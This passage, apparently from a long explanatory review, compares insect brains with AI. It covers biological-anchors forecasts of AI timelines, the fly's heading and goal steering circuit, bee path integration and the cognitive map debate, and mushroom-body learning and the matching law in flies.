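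Even in the fly, some of the wiring seems to follow general rules more than a list of individual connections. The inputs to Kenyon cells are close to random, and random wiring takes very little information to specify.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea in artificial networks. They trained a small network, standing in for the genome, to generate the weights of a large one. Before any training of its own, the large network could perform almost as well as a fully trained one, even when the small network was several orders of magnitude smaller. On harder problems, networks generated this way also adapted better to new tasks.

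A small inherited description can give a network a great deal of ability, which complicates comparisons with GPT-3. GPT-3 started from random values, so its training had to supply the equivalent of both what an insect inherits and what it learns. Counting only a bee's learnable synapses leaves out most of what it can do, but its full synapse count greatly exceeds what its genes had to specify.

### Forecasting AI from brains

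Forecasters have mostly compared brains and machines by computation instead of by size. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the approach back to Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that machines would match people by 2010 and had moved the date to 2040 by 1999. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, gave the method its most careful form. Leaving aside smaller terms, his formula is:

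FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike + neurons × FLOP/s per neuron

A spike is one electrical signal. The first product covers the effects of spikes arriving at synapses, and the second covers the processing that determines whether each neuron sends a spike of its own. For the human brain, he uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The second product has the same range, based on 10¹¹ neurons at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s each.

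The bottom of the range comes from treating the arrival of a spike as a single multiplication. *More than MACs* (2025) makes the same simplification to compare the energy use of brains and chips, but calls it "undoubtedly reductive". Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software. Modeling every neuron the way Beniaguev does could raise the requirement to around 10²¹ FLOP/s.

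Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She wanted to know when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her method is known as biological anchors, and its main version runs as follows:

1. Take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and multiply by ten, because she guessed that 2020 algorithms were less efficient than the brain.
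2. Convert this to parameters. If a model runs about once a second and uses each parameter for 1 to 100 operations per run, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s corresponds to about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
3. Estimate how much training data a model of that size needs, based on how the needs of existing models grew with size. This gives about 10¹³ examples.
4. Multiply 10¹⁶ by 10¹³ to get 10²⁹ FLOP for training, and up to a billion times more if each example is a long task.
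5. Work out when falling prices, better algorithms and bigger budgets will make that much computation affordable.

Cotra gave this approach 65% of the weight and spread most of the rest over three other anchors: the computation a brain does from birth to age 32, the size of the human genome, and the computation done by all animals over evolution. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains that the evolution anchor assumes the average ancestor had the brainpower of a roundworm. The median forecast was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

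The comparison with insects was a check on the first step of the calculation. If a model that uses as much computation as a bee brain is about as capable as a bee, then a model that uses as much as a human brain might be about as capable as a person. Cotra thought that image models roughly matched bees at visual tasks, and that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, was about as sophisticated as a bee.

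### Bees against an image model

Eleni Shor, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, tested Cotra's comparison in *How Does Bee Learning Compare with Machine Learning?* (2021). Shor took the bees' results from a 2004 experiment by Shaowu Zhang and colleagues. Each bee entered a maze, saw a sample picture and flew into a second chamber, from which it could see four more pictures on the far wall of a third. The tube by the picture identical to the sample led to sugar water. Over three days, each bee made about 80 rewarded visits and learned to choose the matching picture.

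The experimenters then showed pictures that matched the sample only in kind (star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems or landscapes). The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing, without having been trained to sort pictures by kind. They had also scored about 60% with identical pictures. Shor attributes this to blurred vision, because each picture covered only about 20 × 20 pixels of the bee's view.

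Shor compared the bees with a 2019 model by Kwonjoon Lee and colleagues. Given one labelled picture from each of five categories, the model classifies a new 32 × 32 pixel picture correctly 72.8% of the time. Shor estimated that the bees' 60% with four options is equivalent to about 55% with five. The model therefore did better, though its pictures were probably easier to tell apart. The model was the weakest on Shor's list, and the best scored about 90%.

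Shor estimated the model's computation by scaling down ResNet-18, a similar network with 18 layers that uses 5 × 10⁸ FLOP on a picture of 112 × 112 pixels. Lee's network has 12 layers:

5 × 10⁸ × (12/18) × (32/112)² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture

Shor writes 122 instead of 112, apparently by mistake, and so gets 2 × 10⁷. For the bee, Shor used Carlsmith's formula with a billion synapses and a million neurons, assigned a third of the total to the mushroom bodies, and guessed that a bee takes five seconds to choose. The table shows Shor's central values and the results at either end of Carlsmith's ranges.

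| | Low | Shor's estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Whole bee brain, FLOP/s | 2 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| A third of the brain for five seconds, FLOP | 3 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹² |

Dividing 2 × 10¹⁰ by 2 × 10⁷ gives Shor's result that the bee uses about a thousand times as much computation as the model.

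The figure for the model is probably much too low. ResNet-18 shrinks its picture early on, while Lee's network processes the picture at full size in its first layers and has wider later layers. Adding up its layers gives about 5 × 10⁸ multiplications per picture, which means the bee uses about forty times as much computation as the model, not a thousand times. Given the ranges in the table, the bee could use anywhere from slightly less computation than the model to several thousand times more. The network has about 12 million parameters, roughly as many as the fly network has connections, and uses each of them about 40 times per picture.

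The bees learned the matching task in about 80 visits, while Lee's model trained on tens of thousands of labelled pictures before it took the test. Shor calls bees more sample-efficient by orders of magnitude, but adds that they may have started with useful knowledge from evolution. Zador's argument makes that likely.

When Shor put the thousandfold difference into Cotra's model, the median for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor had little confidence in the number and suggested 2045 instead.

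Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that the comparison favoured the model:

- Bees also use their eyes to detect movement and judge distance, while the model needs only whatever helps it classify pictures.
- Bees would probably cope better with very different pictures, such as stylised drawings. Another commenter remembered bees as poor at abstract shapes, but Shor pointed to experiments in which they did well.
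- A bee may recognise the right picture and still land elsewhere because it wants something else. Its real accuracy could be 90% when it picks the right tube 60% of the time.

Shah guessed that a transformative model would need about a twentieth of the computation of a human brain, which also put the median at around 2045. His first objection is the most serious, because a bee can't switch off the rest of its visual system to save computation. The experiment can't distinguish a distracted bee from a short-sighted one.

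### Biological anchors in 2026

The number Shor and Shah disagreed about turned out to matter less than the speed of progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes John Crox's comparison of the forecasts with what had happened since 2020. Cotra had expected the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew about 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and chip prices but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%. When Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

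At 10.7-fold a year, Shor's entire thousandfold gap between bee and machine amounts to less than three years of progress.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that the anchors held up well and that one bad estimate spoiled the forecast. But *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that averaging several anchors helps only if the reasoning behind them is sound, and that counting the computation done by roundworms should have been a warning that it wasn't. Astral Codex Ten had already argued that dropping the extreme anchors barely changes the answer. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the brain was the right thing to measure, and the same post allows that the method may just have been lucky.

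Forecasters have largely moved on to measuring the models themselves. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project now uses three trends to estimate how much computation it will take to automate programming. These are how much AI speeds up programmers, AI companies' revenue, and the time horizon of their models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

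Cotra now works at METR, the organisation that measures time horizons. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By February it had already risen from about five hours to about 12. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours.

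## How flies and bees hold a goal direction and find their way home

Counting a fly's synapses reveals little about how it produces any particular behaviour, but biologists can now trace how it keeps to a chosen direction, from sensory signal to turn. A hungry fly with nothing nearby to attract it will often pick a direction, apparently at random, and walk that way for hundreds of body lengths. If something knocks it off course, it usually turns back to that direction, so it must store a goal, like the rats that learned a place in the plus-shaped maze.

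### The compass and the goal

*A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues, 2021) maps the roughly 3,000 neurons of the fly's central complex. These include the EPG cells, which are arranged in a ring. At any moment only a group of neighbouring EPG cells is strongly active, and this bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, like a compass needle. The bump follows landmarks such as the sun when there are any, and can keep tracking the fly's turns without them. FC2 cells, arranged in columns across the neighbouring fan-shaped body, also carry a bump of activity, which marks the direction the fly is trying to go.

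Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, showed this by separating where flies were facing from where they wanted to go. They glued each fly to a holder above a floating ball, so it could walk a long way while its head stayed still under a microscope. A curved screen around the fly showed a bright bar, which moved as the sun would when the fly tried to turn.

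Every two minutes the bar jumped 90° to one side and stayed there for two seconds, as if the fly had been turned. The EPG bump moved by about 90°. The FC2 bump stayed where it was on average, and the fly then turned back to its old course. The team counted only the 7% of trials in which the fly had been walking steadily and clearly returned to its earlier direction. Excluding the others makes sense because a fly that wandered off may have changed its goal, but it left just 14 trials for the EPG cells and 17 for the FC2 cells. Looser criteria that admitted 59% of the trials gave generally the same result.

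The bump could have accompanied the goal without setting it, so the team also moved the bump artificially. They bred flies with a light-sensitive protein in their FC2 cells and aimed a laser at one of two spots, about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart. Since the full width represents a full circle, the two spots should correspond to roughly opposite directions. The flies tended to hold one steady direction while the laser was on one spot and another while it was on the other. Across 16 flies, the two directions differed by 166° on average, close to the predicted difference of about 173°. Ten flies without the protein did not switch direction this way. Stimulating some FC2 cells also reduced activity in the others, which may keep the fly to one goal at a time.

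FC2 activity may only pass on a goal that the fly stores elsewhere. Mussells Pires and colleagues noticed that the FC2 bump sometimes drifted while the fly's longer-term course stayed the same. The fly could store its long-term goal in the strength of the synapses onto FC2 cells, or in chemical changes inside them.

### Working out which way to turn

A third type of cell, PFL3, receives both the heading and the goal. The fly has 24 of these cells, and half send output to the left side of the brain and half to the right. More activity on one side makes the fly turn towards that side.

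The two halves receive the heading signal shifted in opposite directions. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, put the shift at 67.5° each way, where earlier studies had put it at 90°. To see what the shift does, measure all angles clockwise and let H be the fly's heading and G its goal. Each cell also has a preferred direction p, and the preferred directions are spread evenly round the circle. The inputs are then:

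right cell: cos(H + 67.5° − p) + cos(G − p)

left cell: cos(H − 67.5° − p) + cos(G − p)

If each cell's output were proportional to its input, the fly would never turn. For every cell that receives some input, the cell with the opposite preferred direction receives exactly the negative of it, so the outputs on each side would always sum to zero. Adding a constant background activity would raise both sums by the same amount, so the left and right sides would still match whatever the heading and the goal.

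Real neurons respond more than proportionally, so that doubling a strong input more than doubles the output. The simplest way to represent this is to square the input:

(x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy

The last term multiplies heading by goal. Averaged over all the preferred directions, x² and y² each come to ½, and 2xy comes to the cosine of the angle between the shifted heading and the goal. This gives:

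right side = 1 + cos(H − G + 67.5°)

left side = 1 + cos(H − G − 67.5°)

right − left = 2 sin 67.5° × sin(G − H) ≈ 1.85 sin(G − H)

A positive result means a turn to the right. If the goal is 60° to the fly's right, the right side averages 1 + cos 7.5° = 1.99 and the left side 1 + cos 127.5° = 0.39, so the difference is 1.60 and the fly turns right. The difference shrinks as the fly turns and reaches zero when the fly faces the goal. The exact shift hardly matters, since a shift of 90° would only change the 1.85 to 2.

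Squaring can't be literally correct, because it would make a strongly suppressed cell fire rapidly. Adding 2 to every input before squaring fixes this and leaves the difference between the sides unchanged. Both teams used more realistic response curves and also got a turning signal shaped like a sine wave.

The recordings fit this account. The formulas predict that the PFL3 cells on each side should be most active when the fly faces 67.5° to one side of its goal, and Mussells Pires and colleagues found peaks at about 70°. Westeinde and colleagues found that the goal changed how strongly a cell's firing depended on heading, but did not detect this effect in the cell's voltage, as expected if the cell adds its two inputs and the multiplication happens when it converts voltage into firing. The cells also cause turns. When Mussells Pires and colleagues stimulated PFL3 cells on one side, flies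 turned towards that side on 92% of trials. Stimulating PFL1 cells, which look similar but connect differently, had no such effect.

### Facing directly away

If the goal is directly behind the fly, the formula gives 1.85 × sin 180° = 0. Both sides have the same activity, 0.62, so there is no signal to turn. Engineers call this false nulling, and it affects any device that steers by the sine of its error. A fly facing almost directly away from its goal would also turn too slowly, because the signal at 170° is as weak as at 10°.

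Twelve PFL2 cells reduce the problem. They receive the same goal signal and a heading signal shifted by 180°, so by the same reasoning their average activity is 1 − cos(G − H), which is highest when the fly faces directly away from its goal.

| Position of the goal | Left PFL3 | Right PFL3 | Right minus left | PFL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0 | 0 |
| 10° to the right | 1.22 | 1.54 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
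| 60° to the right | 0.39 | 1.99 | 1.60 | 0.50 |
| 170° to the right | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 1.98 |
| Directly behind | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 2.00 |

Each PFL2 cell connects equally to both sides of the brain, so it can't determine which way the fly turns. Its signals go to an intermediate cell on each side that also receives PFL3 signals. The PFL2 signals push that cell onto the steep part of its response curve, where a small difference between the left and right PFL3 signals becomes a large one. The fly therefore turns fast when it is 170° from its goal direction and gently when it is 10° away. At exactly 180° there is no difference to amplify, but random variation soon produces one.

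Real flies did turn quickly when facing away from the goal, and they turned at least as fast after the bar jumped 180° as after it jumped 90°. When Westeinde and colleagues activated PFL2 cells with a chemical, flies that had been walking forward stepped backwards and turned, often in an unpredictable direction. In the team's simulations, steering strongly at every angle made the simulated fly overshoot and swing from side to side. Boosting the signal only for large errors avoided this.

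Flies don't always steer back toward their goal after a jump. In one analysis, the team counted only 157 of 701 jumps of 90°, and 91 of 624 jumps of 180°, as corrected. Jumps changed the voltage of PFL2 and PFL3 cells more when flies held a steady course and corrected the jump than when they wandered and ignored it. The team suggests that the brain turns the inputs to these cells up or down, which would let a fly pursue a goal with more or less commitment. Steering also depends on other signals. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* reports that DNa02, one of the neurons through which PFL3 cells steer the body, also receives signals about smell and temperature.

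### Disabling the circuit

If PFL3 cells compare heading with goal, flies should be worse at keeping a goal direction without them. Mussells Pires and colleagues had genetic tools that disabled only about 10 of the 24 cells, and the rest could still support many goal directions. The team therefore designed a task that required each fly to remember several directions.

Air blew at the fly for 30 seconds from one of six directions, and the fly turned to face it. The air then stopped and the bar jumped 180°, so a fly that kept walking straight would now be going the wrong way relative to the bar. Normal flies usually turned back to the wind's original direction relative to the bar, and some managed this for all six directions. Flies with disabled PFL3 cells managed between 0.55 and 1.33 fewer directions on average, depending on the genetic method. That is a small effect, but simulations with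 7 to 17 cells missing predicted about the same loss. The first run of the main experiment gave a borderline result, and the second gave a clear one.

Flies with disabled EPG cells still faced the wind while it blew, but they couldn't return to its direction afterwards. A fly can turn towards a wind it feels without using a compass, but it apparently needs the compass to hold that direction as a goal once the wind has gone.

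### Adding up a journey

To find its hive after an outward trip that may have wandered between many flowers, a bee needs to know both the direction and the distance. Bees and ants keep a running estimate of both by adding up their own movements, a process called path integration.

Stone, Webb and colleagues (2017), in *An Anatomically Constrained Model for Path Integration in the Bee Brain*, proposed how the central complex could do it. They found that signals for compass direction and for speed come together there. The compass uses the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and speed comes from how fast the ground appears to stream past. In their model, each of a set of memory cells stands for one compass direction and increases its stored value when the bee moves the opposite way. Its value changes by

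−distance × cos(heading − cell's direction)

Suppose a bee flies 300 metres east and then 400 metres north. With eight directions, the stored values change like this:

| Cell's direction | Change from 300 m east | Change from 400 m north | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | −400 | −400 |
| Northeast | −212 | −283 | −495 |
| East | −300 | 0 | −300 |
| Southeast | −212 | +283 | +71 |
| South | 0 | +400 | +400 |
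| Southwest | +212 | +283 | +495 |
| West | +300 | 0 | +300 |
| Northwest | +212 | −283 | −71 |

The totals form a wave with a height of 500 that peaks at 217° on the compass, slightly south of southwest. The hive is 500 metres away in that direction. The eight values together contain both numbers, though no single cell stores either. Because neurons can't have negative activity, the model's cells start at a midpoint and go up or down from there.

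To go home, the bee uses the wave as its goal and steers with a circuit like the fly's. The memory cells keep adding up movement, so after 250 metres on the right course every value has halved. When the bee arrives, the wave is flat and the steering signal disappears. The simulated bee then begins to loop around in search of the hive, as real insects do.

*The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* (Le Moël, Stone and colleagues, 2019) tested an extended version of the model. In all 827 trials, the simulated insect wandered at random and then successfully returned home. The researchers left out trips that ended far from the nest, because the memory cells reach their maximum there and can't record any more distance. According to PBS's *Bee-Brained Robot Reveals Nature's Navigation Secrets*, the original model also guided a small robot, run by a smartphone, directly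 back to its start after a random route.

The weak point is the memory. Goulard, Heinze and Webb (2023) acknowledge in *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* that there is no direct evidence that cells in this region add up distance. The 2017 model suggested that cells might hold the total by exciting one another in a loop. However, ants and dung beetles chilled until they stop moving lose their sense of how far away home is but still know its direction. If one loop of activity held both, the cold should have erased both. Bumblebees keep both after the same treatment, at least over short distances, so different insects may store them differently.

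### Storing more than one vector

Bees return to good feeding places day after day, so they must remember more than the vector for the current trip. Le Moël and colleagues added one hypothetical memory cell to the model for each place. When the simulated insect finds food, that cell's 16 output synapses store a copy of the current home vector. Back at the nest, where the home vector is zero, activating the cell subtracts the stored vector from it. The insect then steers as though it were on the far side of the nest from the food, so heading "home" takes it to the food. This worked in 94% of 827 trials.

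The same subtraction lets a bee take shortcuts. Suppose the bee in the example above also remembers a feeder 600 metres due east of the hive. It is at its usual feeder, 300 metres east and 400 metres north of the hive, and finds it empty. If it recalls the other feeder, subtracting one home vector from the other gives 300 metres east and 400 metres south. The bee then flies 500 metres straight to the second feeder, along a route it has never flown. This requires only two stored vectors and a circuit that can subtract them, not a picture of the area.

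Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, looked for stored vectors in real bumblebees. They clipped the bees' wings and let them walk from the hive to a feeder in the middle of a bare round arena 1.5 metres across. Their only compass cue was a patch of polarised light overhead. After three days, the team rotated the polarisation by 90°.

After the rotation, a bee that added up its steps on the way out under the new pattern would walk back towards the real hive, while one that relied on a direction memorised during the three days would go off at a right angle to that route. On their first trips that day, bees searched mostly where the memorised direction would have led them. Over ten trips, they shifted their search to the real hive.

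To check whether the bees had simply learned to distrust the old memory and rely on adding up their steps, the team waited until a bee had gone the right way twice in a row, then carried it to the feeder on its next two trips, so that it had no steps to add up. The 13 bees tested still headed mainly along the line to the hive. They also searched the old spot, though less. So they had formed a new lasting memory without erasing the old one, and could use either.

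The experiments were small, and two early ones that should have given the same result didn't. One group of bees mostly followed the old memory, while the other mostly followed the steps it had just taken. Patel and colleagues attribute the difference to less foraging by the second hive during training, which is plausible, but they proposed this after seeing the results. The main result also comes from a single feeder, and the team didn't test whether bees can store vectors at several places and combine them.

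If bees can store vectors, they might do so in neurons that link the central complex with areas that receive signals from the mushroom body. *A projectome of the bumblebee central complex* describes 15 to 20 of these neurons in each half of the brain. Nobody yet knows what they do. If each held one vector, as in one model, a bumblebee could remember at most 30 to 40 vectors.

### Do bees have a map?

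Psychologists used to treat new shortcuts as evidence that an animal has a cognitive map, a single representation of its surroundings from which it can work out a route between any two places. Most neuroscientists accept that mammals have one. Randolf Menzel, a neurobiologist at the Freie Universität Berlin, has argued for decades that honeybees do too. In *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (2023), he writes that bees experience the world as a "metric layout" oriented by the sun. Several researchers who study insect navigation disagree, including Barbara Webb of the University of Edinburgh, who helped build the models of path integration described above.

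Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers move bees. They attach a tiny antenna to a bee so that radar can track it, catch it as it leaves a feeder, and release it somewhere else. In 2005 Menzel's group reported that such bees first flew the course that would have taken them home from the feeder. The bees then searched, and finally flew straight to the hive, or to the feeder and then the hive, from places where they could see neither. A running total of the bee's own movements can't explain that last flight, because it doesn't include the distance and direction the bee was carried.

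Familiar views might explain it, though. A bee may have flown over the release site before and learned which way to go when it sees that landscape. In 2014, *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*, by Menzel and others, reported that displaced bees got home even after an anaesthetic had shifted their internal clocks, which makes them misjudge direction from the sun. Allen Cheung, Webb and others replied with *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, and neither side changed its position.

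A bee that has found food performs a waggle dance, running along the comb while shaking its body. The angle and length of the run indicate the food's direction and distance from the hive. In a study announced by the Freie Universität Berlin (2023), researchers caught bees that had just followed a dance and released them away from the hive. The bees first flew in roughly the direction the dance had indicated, but their later searches leaned towards the food's true location and away from the spot they would have reached by following the dance's directions from the release point.

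That is the best evidence so far for Menzel's side. The dance gives a direction and distance from the hive, so a bee that corrects for being moved must have some idea of where it is relative to the hive. This rules out the simplest alternative, in which bees have only a running total and some remembered food vectors. It doesn't rule out what Patel and colleagues call a vector map, in which a bee stores a home vector for each place it knows. A displaced bee that recognised its surroundings could recall the home vector for that place, add the dance vector, and fly to the food.

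In *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures*, Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025) released bees that had followed a waggle dance. One release site had a landmark like the path these bees knew, and the other did not. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), bees at the first site flew about as straight and as far as bees that left from the hive, while those at the second flew further and searched more widely. The team concludes that bees combine the dance with a cognitive map and so expect to see particular things on the way. The result doesn't require a cognitive map, because bees that had learned to follow a path towards food could show the same difference without knowing how the path relates to anything else.

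In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, Messerich, Landgraf, Webb and colleagues (2025) made bees fly through tunnels that took them off course. On leaving the tunnel, the bees turned at once and, as a group, headed for where the food should have been, as path integration predicts. Bees also navigate by what they see. In the University of Freiburg's *Honey bees navigate more precisely than previously thought* (2026), researchers followed bees with a drone. Each bee kept to its own route past distinctive features of the landscape, and flew to the same destination far more precisely than a waggle dance could have directed it.

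Both sides now accept that bees store vectors and recognise places. They disagree about whether a bee also keeps the relations between those places in one common layout or works them out when needed. It is hard to settle this with field experiments because researchers rarely know every route a bee has flown before. Raising bees indoors would solve this problem, but an arena 1.5 metres wide is a poor substitute for several square kilometres of countryside.

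### How few cells a goal needs

Bees could navigate in either way with very few neurons. Based on simulations, Patel and colleagues think several hundred would be enough for a vector map. In the fly, 24 PFL3 cells make the final comparison of heading and goal, and 12 PFL2 cells adjust its strength. The goal these cells use is easy to replace. In the wind experiment, some flies took on six new directions in one session and could keep to a remembered direction for minutes after the wind stopped.

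Such a small circuit can be accurate because its layout matches the problem. Its columns stand for compass directions around a circle, and waves of activity across them behave like arrows on a map, so adding two waves adds the arrows. In the model by Mussells Pires and colleagues, the direction at which the fly stops turning differs from the goal by a standard deviation of only 0.06°. Westeinde and colleagues simulated 1,000 cells of each type for convenience and found that cutting them to the real number didn't change their conclusions. More cells would help average out noise, but the geometry already works with a dozen on each side. The layout also limits the circuit to goals that are directions or places.

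## Learning and foraging decisions in the mushroom body

The central complex can steer a bee to a flower patch, but the bee also has to learn which flowers are worth visiting. Insects do much of this learning in the mushroom body. Biologists know the circuit best in fruit flies, where it mainly processes smells.

### From a smell to approach or avoidance

A fly has about fifty types of smell receptor, and each type sends signals to its own group of input neurons, called projection neurons. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) uses the brain that Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped, in which 685 projection neurons connect to 5,177 Kenyon cells. These connect to only 96 output neurons, some of which promote approaching a smell and others avoiding it. Another 323 neurons supply dopamine, and Liu treats 307 of them as reward signals and 16 as punishment signals.

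The honeybee's circuit has the same layout, but its middle layer of Kenyon cells is far larger. Strube-Bloss, Herrera-Valdez and Smith (2012), in *Ensemble Response in Mushroom Body Output Neurons of the Honey Bee*, give only about 800 projection neurons and 400 output neurons on each side of the brain.

Each of the fly's Kenyon cells samples about six of the fifty input types, mostly at random, and fires only when several of them are active together. A single large neuron on each side of the brain also receives signals from all the Kenyon cells and inhibits them, silencing all but the most strongly driven. The resulting code is sparse, meaning that any one smell activates few Kenyon cells. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (Parnas, Manoim and Lin, 2024) describes experiments in which smells activated 59% of projection neurons on average but only 6% of Kenyon cells.

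Suppose a fly gets an electric shock while it smells something:

1. The smell activates its small set of Kenyon cells.
2. The shock activates punishment dopamine neurons. They release dopamine throughout one section of the mushroom body, where Kenyon cells connect to an output neuron that promotes approach.
3. In that section, the synapses of the Kenyon cells that were just active become weaker. The other cells' synapses stay as they were, even though the dopamine reaches them too.
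4. The next time the fly meets the smell, the approach signal is weaker and the avoidance signal is unchanged, so the fly turns away.

Sugar instead weakens synapses onto output neurons that promote avoidance. In both cases the fly learns by suppressing the wrong response. Dopamine that arrives just before the smell strengthens the synapses rather than weakening them.

### Learning quickly without overwriting

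Training an ordinary artificial network adjusts nearly all of its weights with every example, so learning a second task tends to erase the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Engineers usually avoid this by mixing the tasks together and changing the weights only slightly with each example, which requires many examples. A fly can make large changes to its synapses because a new smell mostly uses different ones from the smells it has already learned.

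Models of one mushroom body usually assume 2,000 Kenyon cells, of which a smell activates 5%, or 100. If each smell activates a random set, two smells share 100 × 0.05 = 5 cells on average. A shock that silenced all of the first smell's synapses would then reduce the approach signal for the second by only 5%. If each smell activated 59% of the cells, the loss would be 59%. But even at 5%, after ten punished smells about 40% of an eleventh smell's synapses (1 − 0.95¹⁰) would already be weak.

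Similar smells share more cells than this, which helps a fly treat two slightly different whiffs of the same fruit alike. A code can also be too sparse. If each smell activated only one cell, the fly would miss the smell whenever that cell failed to fire. *Induction of aversive learning through thermogenetic activation of Kenyon cell ensembles* (2014) used heat to activate random Kenyon cells directly while shocking the flies. Flies learned when about 116 cells were active but not when about 76 were.

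In *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies*, Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha (2021) tested the principle on pictures. Their network expanded each input into a sparse code and changed only the weights between active cells and the correct output. It learned to recognise 20 kinds of handwritten digit and clothing, two at a time, and saw each picture once. At the end of training, its accuracy on each pair was on average 7 percentage points lower than when it had just learned that pair. The best of three methods designed to prevent forgetting lost 24 points, and a standard network of the same size forgot almost everything except the last pair. Sparse coding made a bigger difference than restricting the weight changes. Versions with it averaged 64% accuracy, compared with 7% for versions without it. However, the pictures were processed into a convenient form before the network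 received them, so it had to learn which label goes with which pattern but not how to extract those patterns from raw images.

The evidence from a simulated fly brain is weaker. In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) paired one smell with punishment and then a second. The model learned the second smell 85.5% as strongly as an untrained model did and kept 88% of what it had learned about the first. But to get enough Kenyon cells to fire, Asis had to multiply the strength of their inputs by eight, a number the connectome doesn't determine. With a factor of six, the second smell had only about a quarter of the effect.

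Asis also found that a simulated fly can't keep adapting to change if its learning rule only weakens synapses. The fly went through four rounds. In each round, punishments first followed the smell, and then the same number came before it. With the weakening rule, the fly got stuck after one round. With a rule that also strengthened synapses when dopamine came before the smell, it unlearned and relearned its response in all four. Real flies must have some way of strengthening weakened synapses, because food sources change.

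### Matching choices to rewards

In *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023) studied how individual flies keep up with such changes. Each fly walked in a small Y-shaped arena, with clean air in the arm it stood in and a different smell in each of the other two. When the fly reached the end of a scented arm, a flash of red light could activate its sugar-sensing neurons, which the team had made light-sensitive. The fly tasted sugar without filling up, so it kept choosing for hundreds of trials. After each choice, the arena reset with clean air in the arm the fly had just chosen.

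In the main experiment, 18 flies each made 240 choices in three blocks of 80. Each smell had its own probability of reward, which changed from block to block. A reward that became available stayed until the fly collected it, much as a refilled flower holds its nectar until an insect visits.

The flies roughly followed the matching law, which the psychologist Richard Herrnstein proposed in 1961. It predicts that an animal divides its choices in proportion to the rewards it has received:

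choices of A / choices of B = rewards from A / rewards from B

For example, suppose that before every choice a reward becomes available for smell A with probability 0.5 and for smell B with probability 0.2. If a fly picks a smell at random on a fraction c of trials, the chance that a reward is waiting there is p / (p + c − pc), where p is the smell's probability. Over 90 choices, the fly can expect the following:

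| Choices of A and B | Rewards from A | Rewards from B | Rewards per choice, A and B | Total rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 and 45 | 30 | 15 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 45 |
| 72 and 18 | 40 | 10 | 0.56 and 0.56 | 50 |
| 90 and 0 | 45 | 0 | 0.50 and none | 45 |

Only the middle row satisfies the matching law, with a 4:1 ratio of A to B in both choices and rewards. That split also earns the most rewards, because a fly that always chooses A leaves rewards uncollected at B. Real flies undermatched slightly, meaning their choices were a little less lopsided than their rewards. Monkeys, mice and honeybees also match, and undermatching is common across species.

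A much simpler strategy is to stay with a smell after a reward and switch after an unrewarded choice. When Rajagopalan and colleagues simulated this strategy, it predicted the flies' choices poorly. After the probabilities changed, flies took 15 to 20 trials to settle into a new pattern, whereas a fly that remembered only its last choice would have adjusted almost at once. An average over flies that each switched suddenly at different times could also look gradual, so the team checked how well past rewards predicted each fly's next choice. A model using the last 15 trials did better than one using only the last trial. The influence of past rewards faded with a time constant of about seven trials on average, so a reward seven choices ago counted about 37% as much as the latest one.

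This learning depended on the mushroom body. When the team removed one type of dopamine receptor from the Kenyon cells, six flies showed no detectable learning over 60 trials in which one smell was always rewarded and the other never was. Seven normal flies did learn.

### Reward minus expected reward

The simplest rule for the circuit ignores what the fly expects:

Δw = −η × K × R

Here w is the strength of a synapse from a Kenyon cell to an output neuron that makes the fly reject a smell. K is the Kenyon cell's activity, R is the reward (1 or 0) and η sets the step size. A lower w makes the fly more likely to accept the smell. The alternative subtracts the expected reward E, a running average over recent choices:

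Δw = −η × K × (R − E)

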